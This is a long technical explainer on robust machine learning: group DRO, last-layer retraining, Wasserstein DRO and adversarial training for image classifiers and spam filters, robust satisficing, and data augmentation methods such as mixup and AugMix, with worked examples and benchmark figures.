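ERM's 85.5% on Waterbirds is the most surprising number in the table, because Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues had found 60.0% with standard settings and 63.7% after a smaller search. Some of the apparent benefit of a robust objective comes from using group labels to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by about 15 points for both ERM and group DRO.

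For data without group labels, Liu and colleagues train twice. They train a model briefly with ERM, then train a second model on a dataset that repeats the first model's training mistakes many times. They hope that a briefly trained model relies on the misleading feature, so that its mistakes come mostly from the groups where the feature misleads. This worked on Waterbirds, where the worst group made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the mistakes, and the first model got 87.5% of that group wrong.

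In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA and 72.6% on MultiNLI. DRO with CVaR, which also trains without group labels, reached 75.9%, 64.4% and 68.0%, and ERM reached 72.6%, 47.2% and 67.9%. CVaR reselects the highest-loss examples at each step. On Waterbirds, the selected examples alternated between the worst group and others, at times covering only a fifth of the worst group. Training twice also did worse, at 77.1%, when Liu and colleagues updated its list of mistakes every ten passes.

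The better-tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues equals or beats training twice on all three datasets, so the size of training twice's gain over ERM is in doubt. Training twice also still needs some group labels for choosing settings. When settings are chosen by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy drops to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. The labelled set can be small, though. On Waterbirds, 119 pictures were enough.

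### What ERM has already learned

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on pictures in which every bird had the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey. That is about the same as for a network trained on balanced data.

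Their remedy is to retrain only the last layer of an ERM network, by logistic regression on held-out data with equally large groups. This takes minutes and needs group labels only for the held-out data. It raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI, close to or above group DRO. So on these datasets ERM learned features good enough for every group, and went wrong mainly in how the last layer weighted those features.

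Because the Waterbirds network had seen many birds in pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and something harder to recognise below. When the digit indicated the correct label in every training image, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer could still classify the lower half well when it showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks. If the digit indicated the wrong label in just 1% of training images, the new layer worked for cars and trucks as well.

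ERM can thus fail to learn a hard feature when an easy one always predicts the label correctly. Last-layer retraining has also done less well outside the standard benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

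### When nobody has labelled the groups

All these methods need someone to suspect the misleading feature and label at least some examples for it, though the labels can be rough. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues replaced the gender label with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four real groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

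A classifier can also guess the group labels. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, trained one on 988 labelled CelebA pictures and let each training picture count towards several groups in proportion to the guessed probabilities. This method reached 89.4% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO with labels for all 182,637 training and validation pictures reached 88.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the two methods performed about equally well.

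These benchmarks have more examples of rare groups than many users will have. The Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on the two backgrounds, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder without this. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested a dataset with few rare-group examples. The smallest group had 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they found that using it to choose settings was unreliable.

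They also tried to find the groups automatically, by computing which pixels mattered for each decision and clustering the resulting maps. This had trouble with complex features and with groups this small. The method that improved results most consistently needs no group labels and adds training images altered just enough to flip the model's decision.

### New groups and changes within a group

Group DRO does not help a group with no training examples, such as the Finnish mail. Retraining the last layer can help a group missing from the original training data, but only if the held-out data include it.

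The uncertainty set also keeps the distribution within each group fixed, which is a strong assumption when 56 pictures represent all waterbirds on land. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this assumption on CelebA by restricting the blond men to those without glasses in training and those with glasses in testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the usual split.

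They propose an uncertainty set with two levels, in which the adversary chooses the proportions of the groups and can also alter each group a little:

$$\Big\{\sum_g q_g Q_g\ :\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

Here $W_\infty$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that limits the maximum distance any probability mass moves, instead of the average distance. Dividing by $\sqrt{n_g}$ lets the adversary move examples further in small groups. On Waterbirds, it can move examples of waterbirds on land about eight times as far as examples of landbirds on land.

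The algorithm measures distances between the network's internal features, just before the last layer. In each training step, it shifts an example's features in the direction that raises the loss, up to the limit. It then uses the raised loss to update the group weight and the model, as in group DRO.

On the blond men with glasses, this reached 72.1% accuracy, a gain of 12 points. Within the group of waterbirds on land, Jo and colleagues also trained on waterfowl and tested on seabirds, and accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.7%. On coloured digits, where they rotated the rarest group by 90 degrees, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 71.8%, but group DRO's results there varied by about 8 points between runs.

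The 72.1% is still 18 points below what the method achieved on the usual split. The limit $\varepsilon$ allows only small moves in feature space, and putting on glasses may not be a small move. The network also learns the features in which the algorithm measures distance, so it could in principle weaken the adversary by making all its features larger.

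## Training against small changes to the inputs

Reweighting the sample can't prepare a filter for respelled words, such as "pr1ze", that never occur in the sample. To cover such words, the uncertainty set must include distributions over new inputs. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) build such a set from the Wasserstein distance, which can be small even between distributions with no inputs in common.

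### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

Suppose an adversary pays $c(z,z')$ to turn an example $z=(x,y)$ into $z'=(x',y')$. Let this cost be the distance $\|x'-x\|$ if the label stays the same, and infinite if it changes. A transport plan $\pi$ lists how much probability goes from each $z$ to each $z'$. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one distribution into the other:

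$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,[c(z,z')].$$

The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of the training sample. With ten examples and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move all ten by 0.1, or move one by 1 and leave the other nine unchanged.

The damage is limited if the loss changes gradually. Suppose that moving an input by a distance $t$ never changes the loss by more than $Kt$. The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For the cheapest plan from the sample to $Q$,

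$$L_Q(h)-\hat L(h)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(z')-\ell(z)]\le K\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|x'-x\|\le K\rho .$$

The worst-case loss is therefore at most the average training loss plus $K\rho$. If a classifier has an average training cross-entropy of 0.05 and $K=2$, its cross-entropy is at most 0.15 on every distribution within a radius of $\rho=0.05$. With two classes, each misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so the classifier's error rate on these distributions is at most 22%.

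The inequality doesn't apply directly to the 0-1 loss, which jumps at the boundary between the classes. If 30% of the training inputs lie within 0.01 of the boundary, an adversary with a radius of 0.003 can push them all across it.

In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) notes that the inequality is tight for linear models but often too pessimistic for others. One reason is that $K$ is the steepest slope anywhere, including far from the data. Using the average slope at the training examples instead gives a good approximation for very small radii, but not a guaranteed upper limit. Chu's alternative measures how much the loss can rise within each distance of a training example. It also works for losses with no finite $K$.

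### Norm penalties

For a linear classifier, the inequality leads to a familiar form of regularisation. Let the classifier predict the sign of $w\cdot x$, with labels $y=\pm1$ and the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. This loss never changes faster than the margin $y\,w\cdot x$. Write $\|w\|_*$ for the largest change in $w\cdot x$ that a move of length 1 can cause. Then $K$ is at most $\|w\|_*$, and the worst-case loss is at most

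$$\hat L(w)+\rho\,\|w\|_* .$$

The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this limit by moving a small fraction $p$ of the examples a distance $\rho/p$ in the direction that lowers their margins fastest. The loss on each of these examples rises by nearly $\|w\|_*\rho/p$, so the average loss rises by nearly $\rho\|w\|_*$. Training against the worst distribution in the set is therefore the same as ordinary training with a norm penalty whose strength is the radius $\rho$. Both *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) present this equivalence.

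The penalty depends on how we measure distance. With Euclidean distance, $\|w\|_*$ is the length of $w$. If distance means the largest change in any one feature, $\|w\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For $w=(3,-4)$ and a radius of 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

Weight decay penalises the squared length, $\lambda\|w\|^2$. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* points out that a robust problem of this kind doesn't produce that penalty. For a convex loss, however, a linear classifier trained with weight decay can also be a robust solution. If weight decay ends at a nonzero solution $w_\lambda$, the robust penalty $\rho\|w\|$ has the same gradient there when $\rho=2\lambda\|w_\lambda\|$, so $w_\lambda$ is also the robust solution for radius $\rho$. The developer can calculate this radius only after training, because it depends on $\|w_\lambda\|$.

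This penalty can still matter when the model is large enough to fit every example. Without it, training with the logistic loss makes the model's weights grow without bound, and the effect of the example weights fades. The penalty stops this growth. For linear least squares, by contrast, Hanselle and colleagues show that allowing input changes within a small radius $\rho$ adds about $2\rho\|w\|_*$ times the average absolute training error to the loss. This term is zero if the model fits every example exactly.

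The equivalence also depends on treating examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, so that no label can change. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* observes that using an ordinary norm penalty therefore implicitly means assuming that the training labels are correct.

### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, without changing its correct label, to make a classifier err. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) traces the study of such inputs to spam filters and malware detectors. Researchers later found them for image classifiers, speech recognisers and question-answering systems.

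A linear classifier shows how an almost invisible change can have a large effect. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the classifier gives each pixel a weight of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, raising those with negative weights and lowering those with positive ones. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1. A picture correctly classified as positive with a score of 0.8 now scores $-0.2$ and is classified as negative.

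Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their combined effect has a standard deviation of 0.01, a hundredth of the attack's effect. In general, if all weights have the same size, the attack is $\sqrt d$ times as strong as random noise in $d$ dimensions. A classifier can therefore have a low error rate on ordinary and even noisy pictures, while an attacker can make it misclassify almost any picture.

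For a network that outputs probabilities, a Lipschitz constant gives a safe distance around each input. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* by Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022) states that if no class probability changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the prediction stays the same within a distance of $(p_1-p_2)/2L$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities. With probabilities of 90% and 6% and $L=2$, this distance is 0.21.

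### Adversarial training

The usual defence is to train on attacked inputs. Adversarial training looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta;\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst change to each example, and the outer minimisation adjusts the classifier.

1. Take a training example and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the input.
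2. Move the input a short way in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes it more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
3. Repeat several times, then update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered input.

For the linear classifier with a limit of $\varepsilon$ on each feature, the worst change lowers every margin by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so no search is necessary.

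Adversarial training is a form of Wasserstein DRO in which no example may move further than $\varepsilon$, whereas the earlier set limits only the average distance. Chu proves the correspondence for the version of the Wasserstein distance that Jo and colleagues used within groups, which limits the maximum distance.

For neural networks, the inner search may miss the worst change. Sinha and colleagues show that finding it is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, the common units that replace negative values with zero. They therefore charge the adversary for distance instead of setting a limit, replacing each example's loss with

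$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z)=\max_{z'}\ \big[\ell(\theta;z')-\gamma\,c(z,z')\big].$$

Here $c$ is the squared distance between the inputs when the labels match, and it is still infinite when they differ. If the loss has a constant slope $g$, the adversary moves the input by $g/(2\gamma)$. With $\gamma=5$, it moves an example by 0.1 where the slope is 1 and by 0.4 where the slope is 4. Standard adversarial training would let the adversary move both examples by up to the same distance.

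The average of $\phi_\gamma$ also gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss. For any $Q$ within radius $\rho$ of the sample, the cheapest plan satisfies

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(\theta;z')-\gamma c(z,z')\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(z,z')]\le \frac1n\sum_i\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\gamma\rho .$$

If we choose the $\gamma$ that minimises the right-hand side, it equals the worst-case loss. With an added margin of order $1/\sqrt n$ for sampling error, the same formula bounds the loss on distributions within $\rho$ of the true training distribution.

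Computing $\phi_\gamma$ is easy when the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough. The distance penalty then outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so the inner maximisation has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. But a large $\gamma$ also makes the adversary weak, so the method gives guarantees only for small to moderate changes.

Sinha and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, using smooth units in place of ReLU. The inner problem had a single peak for 98% of the training images. Every method, including ERM, scored at least 99% on unaltered test images, and all the adversarially trained networks withstood attacks better than the ERM network. Their network withstood small changes best, but some of the others withstood large changes better. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training. They acknowledge that the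 sampling margin may be too large for the guarantee to be useful in security-critical applications.

### Why a low worst-case training loss may not be enough

Adversarial training is ERM with a different loss. For a finite class, a low worst-case loss on the sample implies a low one on new examples from the same distribution. If we count an example as an error when any permitted change to it causes a mistake, each example still scores 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply as before. For a million filters and 10,000 messages, the margin is still 2.9 percentage points.

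The argument can fail for infinite classes, even very simple ones. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) construct a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no learner can learn robustly if the learner must return a classifier from that class.

Three inputs, A, B and C, are enough to show the idea. They are so far apart that no altered version of one is also an altered version of another. The class has three classifiers. Each gives the label $-1$ at a single point and $+1$ everywhere else. That point lies near A for the first classifier, near B for the second and near C for the third. No classifier gives $-1$ at two points, so the class can't shatter any pair of points and its VC dimension is 1.

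Suppose two of the three inputs each appear half the time, always with label $+1$. The classifier whose weak spot lies near the unused input is perfectly robust. A learner trained only on examples of A can't determine whether B or C is unused. If it guesses, it is wrong half the time, and an attacker then succeeds on half the examples, so the expected error under attack is 1/4.

Plain ERM could return any of the three classifiers, because all have zero ordinary error. ERM on the worst-case loss rules out the classifier with a weak spot near A, but could return either of the others. More examples would solve the problem here, so the full construction uses $3m$ inputs, classifiers with weak spots near $m$ of them, and data on $2m$ of them. If a learner sees only $m$ examples and returns a member of the class, then for some such distribution its error under attack is above 1/8 with probability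 at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues combine these classes for every $m$ into one class, for which no sample size is enough for such a learner.

In the three-input example, a learner allowed to choose a predictor outside the class can simply label everything $+1$. Montasser and colleagues prove that every class of finite VC dimension has a successful learner of this kind. Their learner runs robust ERM on many small subsets of the sample and combines the resulting predictors by boosting, a form of weighted voting, until the majority vote is correct on every permitted change to every training example. A small part of the sample determines the final vote, so the remaining examples serve as a test of it.

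This settles what is possible, but the method isn't practical. The number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension $v$, and training on $n$ examples takes on the order of $n^v$ runs of robust ERM. With 10,000 messages and a VC dimension of 21, that is about $10^{84}$ runs. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether classes of real neural networks have this problem.

### Robust learning can need far more data

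Schmidt and colleagues found a different obstacle, the number of training examples needed, which remains even when the learner may return any classifier. In their model, the two labels are equally common, and the inputs with label $y$ follow a normal distribution centred at $y\theta$ in $d$ dimensions. One labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that resists attacks takes many more.

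Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner takes one training example, multiplies it by its label and uses the result as its weights. Most of each weight is noise, but the noise largely cancels out across the 10,000 features. A new example gets an average score of 10,000 in favour of the right label, with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so mistakes are very rare.

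An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25 lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise in the weights doesn't cancel out in that sum, which is about 40,700, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200 and succeeds roughly half the time. If the learner averages four examples, the weights contain less noise, the attack lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the error rate under attack falls below 1%.

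In this model, the number of examples needed to resist changes of size $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reduce this number by more than a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, every algorithm has an expected error under attack close to one half, about as bad as always giving the same answer. Their proof uses only one fixed change for each label, so the result also covers a distribution shift that does not depend on the classifier.

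The extra data isn't always necessary. In a second model, every feature is $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many examples. But rounding each feature to the nearer value removes small changes, so one example is again enough. Handwritten digits resemble this model because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10 images, an adversarially trained network fitted the whole training set even under attack. On test images, it scored about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. Holtz and colleagues describe other researchers' related finding that networks often lose robustness irreversibly after a short period of adversarial training. The suggested remedy was early stopping, as for group DRO.

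### Current results on attacked images

CIFAR-10 is still a standard benchmark for attacks. Its pictures are made of colour values from 0 to 255, and the usual limit lets an attacker change each value by at most 8. For this limit, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust models classify 82% to 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 27% to 64% under attack. The ordinary model it uses for reference scores 99.44% on unaltered pictures, 5 to 17 points higher than the robust models. The gap is still substantial between robust and ordinary models of the same architecture. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten models from a public leaderboard and finds accuracies under attack from 43.21% to 70.69%.

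The type of limit matters too. When attackers can instead move a picture a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, *VanillaBench* finds that some robust models do about as well as the ordinary one on unaltered pictures, or better.

These scores also depend on the attack, because a weak attack may miss a change that would have worked. The benchmark uses AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable test. The paper also lists an earlier defence whose accuracy ranges from 48% to 60%, depending on the attack. Holtz and colleagues note that one method, which gives more weight to training examples that attackers can defeat in few steps, proved vulnerable to AutoAttack.

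### From small changes to natural shifts

A model's score under attack doesn't measure how well it will handle images from a new hospital or camera. Many natural changes are too large for the guarantee to cover. With 10% less light, a colour value of 200 may fall to 180, more than twice the permitted change. Moving an object slightly to one side can change some values by far more. The Wasserstein inequality still applies to such shifts, but its bound may be too loose to guarantee anything when the radius is large.

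Miller and colleagues found that, for many natural shifts, a model's accuracy before the shift predicts its accuracy after it. A robust model that starts 5 to 17 points lower on unaltered pictures would therefore probably also be less accurate after the shift, unless adversarial training raises its accuracy there above what this relationship predicts.

Measuring distance between a network's internal features may suit natural changes better than measuring distance between pixels. Jo and colleagues achieved a gain on blond men with glasses this way, which is some evidence that training against small changes can help with a natural shift if the changes resemble that shift.

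### Choosing a radius

Like a budget for reweighting, a radius can allow for sampling error or for a real shift. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* by Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026) tests the method on routing traffic and on choosing cheap networks. ERM's solutions did worse on new data than on the training data, while the robust solutions did better on new data than in the worst case computed during training.

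*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews two results on how large the radius must be to account for sampling error. For the set to contain the true training distribution, the radius may have to shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions, but for structured models such as linear ones, a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ is enough. With 10,000 examples in 20 dimensions, and ignoring constants, these radii are 0.63 and 0.01, and neither estimates how far the test distribution will move.

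Li and colleagues study this second problem by comparing ERM and Wasserstein DRO with a newer method, robust satisficing. Instead of a radius, its user chooses an acceptable loss $\tau$. The method then looks for the decision with the smallest $k$ such that, for every distribution $Q$,

$$L_Q\le\tau+k\,W(\hat P,Q),$$

where $\hat P$ is the training sample. A small $k$ means that the loss rises slowly as the distribution moves away.

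Each method has a bound on how much worse it does than the best possible decision for the test distribution. The bounds share a term for the difference between the lowest achievable losses before and after the shift, and each has a term for sampling error. The remaining terms are as follows.

| Method | Effect of the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $K$ times the distance from $P$ to $Q$ | None |
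| Wasserstein DRO | $K$ times the part of that distance beyond the radius | The most that the loss of the best training decision can rise within the radius |
| Robust satisficing | $k$ times the distance from $P$ to $Q$ | The extra training loss that the user accepts |

A larger radius reduces the first term for DRO but raises the second, so the total may not fall. Li and colleagues give an example in which every training observation is $z=1$, the learner chooses $x$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $|1-xz|$. ERM gives $x=1$. With radius $\rho$, the worst-case loss is $(1-x)+\rho x$, so DRO also gives $x=1$ for every radius below 1. Robust satisficing with an accepted extra loss of 0.6 gives $x=0.4$. The table shows the loss when all new observations take another value.

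| New value of $z$ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, and DRO with a radius below 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Robust satisficing | 1.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

DRO gains nothing over ERM here. Robust satisficing does much better after some large shifts, but worse if nothing changes.

Without information about the shift, there is no principled way to tune either method. Li and colleagues therefore consider two kinds of partial knowledge. If the user knows how far the distribution will move but not in which direction, the bounds favour DRO with a radius of that size. If the user knows the direction but greatly underestimates the distance, the bounds can favour robust satisficing. For instance, if $k$ is half of $K$, they favour robust satisficing when the estimated distance is at most half the true one.

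They tested this on a shop that orders two products before knowing the demand. Each unit of unsold stock costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. For this loss, the usual Wasserstein set gives the same order as ERM, so they let the adversary change only the average demand.

When the distance was known and the direction random, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse overall than ERM. DRO's advantage over ERM came mainly from shifts towards the second product, because the robust order contains more of it. When demand moved mostly towards the first product, that extra stock was of the wrong product. Overestimating the distance then made both robust methods worse than ERM.

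The cost of preparing for a shift also affects which method does best. In another simulation, ten stores ordered stock before demand rose, and could later move stock between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. DRO and robust satisficing generally beat ERM when the user underestimated the rise. When the user overestimated it and early orders cost only 5 per unit, stores using DRO ordered so much stock that they did substantially worse than those using ERM or robust satisficing. At 20 per unit, stores using DRO ordered less and could do better than those using robust satisficing.

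## What data augmentation adds

The mail provider can prepare for respelled spam without computing a worst case. It copies its training messages, changes "prize" to "pr1ze" in some of the copies, keeps the labels and runs ERM on the result. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of examples like this. For photographs, the usual alterations are mirror images, crops and slight rotations.

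### The guarantee moves to the wider distribution

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trace the formal version, vicinal risk minimisation, to a paper from 2000 that Vapnik co-wrote. It replaces each training input $x_i$ with a distribution $\nu(\cdot\mid x_i)$ over altered versions of it, and minimises

$$\hat L_\nu(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\nu(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\ell(h(x'),y_i)\big].$$

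Let $\tilde P$ be the distribution we get by drawing an example from $P$ and then altering its input at random. For a fixed classifier and the 0-1 loss, the terms of the sum are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have mean $L_{\tilde P}(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound therefore work as before. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of $M$ classifiers satisfies

$$L_{\tilde P}(h)\le\hat L_\nu(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

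Here $n$ is the number of original messages, so if the provider makes a hundred versions of each of its 10,000 messages, the margin for a million filters is still 2.9 percentage points.

This guarantee holds only for $\tilde P$. Suppose the provider respells half the messages. A filter with a 2% error rate on $\tilde P$ then errs on at most 4% of the respelled messages, since they make up half of the total. But a spammer who switches to "p.r.i.z.e" sends messages that $\tilde P$ never produces, and the filter may miss all of them.

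Augmentation also averages over the alterations, whereas adversarial training trains on the worst one. If a filter fails on one of a hundred equally common respellings, its average error is 1%, but a spammer who finds that respelling gets every message through. The average is the right measure when the respellings are typing errors, but not when a spammer chooses them, which calls for the worst case. The two approaches can be combined, as in the framework of Hanselle and colleagues, where augmentation changes the distribution at the centre of an uncertainty set and DRO widens the set around it.

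### Noise as a weight penalty

In one case we can work out exactly what augmentation does. Let a linear model predict $w\cdot x$ with squared loss, and add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input feature. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2\big]=(y-w\cdot x)^2-2(y-w\cdot x)\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\varepsilon]+\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big]=(y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2 .$$

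The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean 0, and the last term is the variance of $w\cdot\varepsilon$. Averaged over all possible noise, training on noisy copies is therefore the same as weight decay of strength $\sigma^2$. A few noisy copies only approximate this. For $w=(3,-4)$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the penalty is 0.25. Training against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein set did not produce this squared penalty.

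For neural networks, Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that the penalty instead depends on the first derivatives of the network's output. It discourages outputs that change quickly with the input, which isn't the same as discouraging large weights.

The equivalence also stops at linear classifiers. With the logistic loss and a little noise, the extra term for an example is roughly

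$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\|w\|^2\,p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so small amounts of noise act mainly on uncertain examples. Weight decay doesn't depend on the examples at all. With the 0-1 loss, the average error on noisy copies of an example is $\Phi(-y\,w\cdot x/\sigma\|w\|)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves this error unchanged but makes a squared-norm penalty a hundred times larger.

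### Mixup and AugMix

Mixup makes new examples out of pairs of old ones.

1. Draw two training examples at random, and a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
2. Average the two inputs, with weight $\lambda$ on the first and $1-\lambda$ on the second.
3. Average the labels in the same way. A blend of 70% of a cat picture and 30% of a dog picture gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog".
4. Train on the blend as if it were an ordinary example.

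Mixup pushes the model to change its output gradually between training examples, and it makes memorising harder. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues replaced half of the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. After ordinary training, a network fitted the replaced labels almost perfectly and had a test error of 44.6%. With strong mixup, its predictions differed from most of the replaced labels, and its test error was 12.7%.

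Mixup does not change the solution to linear least squares with an intercept, however. Hanselle and colleagues show that the mixup loss is then a multiple of the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the squared average residual. The average residual is already zero at the least-squares solution, so both losses have the same minimiser. With the logistic loss, or a model that is nonlinear in its inputs, the solutions can differ.

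AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of that name, alters one picture at a time.

1. Apply a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
2. Blend the three results with random weights, then blend that picture with the original.
3. Repeat the whole procedure to get a second altered picture.
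4. Train on the loss $\ell(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2)$.

Here $p_0$ is the network's class probabilities for the original picture, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its class probabilities for the altered ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $\mathrm{JS}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the three from their mean, so it is zero when the network gives all three pictures the same probabilities. Short chains and blending keep the altered pictures recognisable, since long chains of operations can make them unrealistic.

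Hendrycks and colleagues tested such methods on ImageNet-C and its CIFAR counterparts, which contain ordinary test images altered by 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five strengths. ImageNet models of the time had an error of 22% on the ordinary images and 64% on the corrupted ones. The table gives average errors over four types of network. "Standard" training already includes flips and crops, and AutoAugment uses operations that an automated search selected for accuracy on ordinary images.

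| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0% | 55.6% |
| Adversarial training | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| AutoAugment | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| Mixup | 23.5% | 52.6% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 38.3% |

To keep the test fair, they removed every operation from AugMix that also appears in the benchmark.

### From one distortion to another

Those results raised the hope that enough augmentation would make a network robust to distortions in general, but an earlier experiment had been discouraging. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted photographs in 16 categories. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random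 amount, even though the two look much alike to a person. Even networks trained on eight kinds of image, leaving out only one of these two noises, scored 11% to 14% on the missing one, compared with 6% for chance and over 70% for a network specialised in that noise.

A similar experiment had the opposite result. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained networks on all but one of the CIFAR-10 corruptions and tested each on the corruption left out of its training. On impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy rose from 54% with ordinary training to 90%. The experiments differ in their images and noise strength, but also in their training corruptions, which for Yin and colleagues' network included two other kinds of pixel noise.

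Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured such resemblances. They describe a transformation $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it makes to the internal features of a trained network. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then

$$\min_{a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $a$ runs over many random alterations from the method and $c$ over random instances of the corruption. Taking the minimum means that a few similar alterations are enough. This fits what they saw when they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, where the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero.

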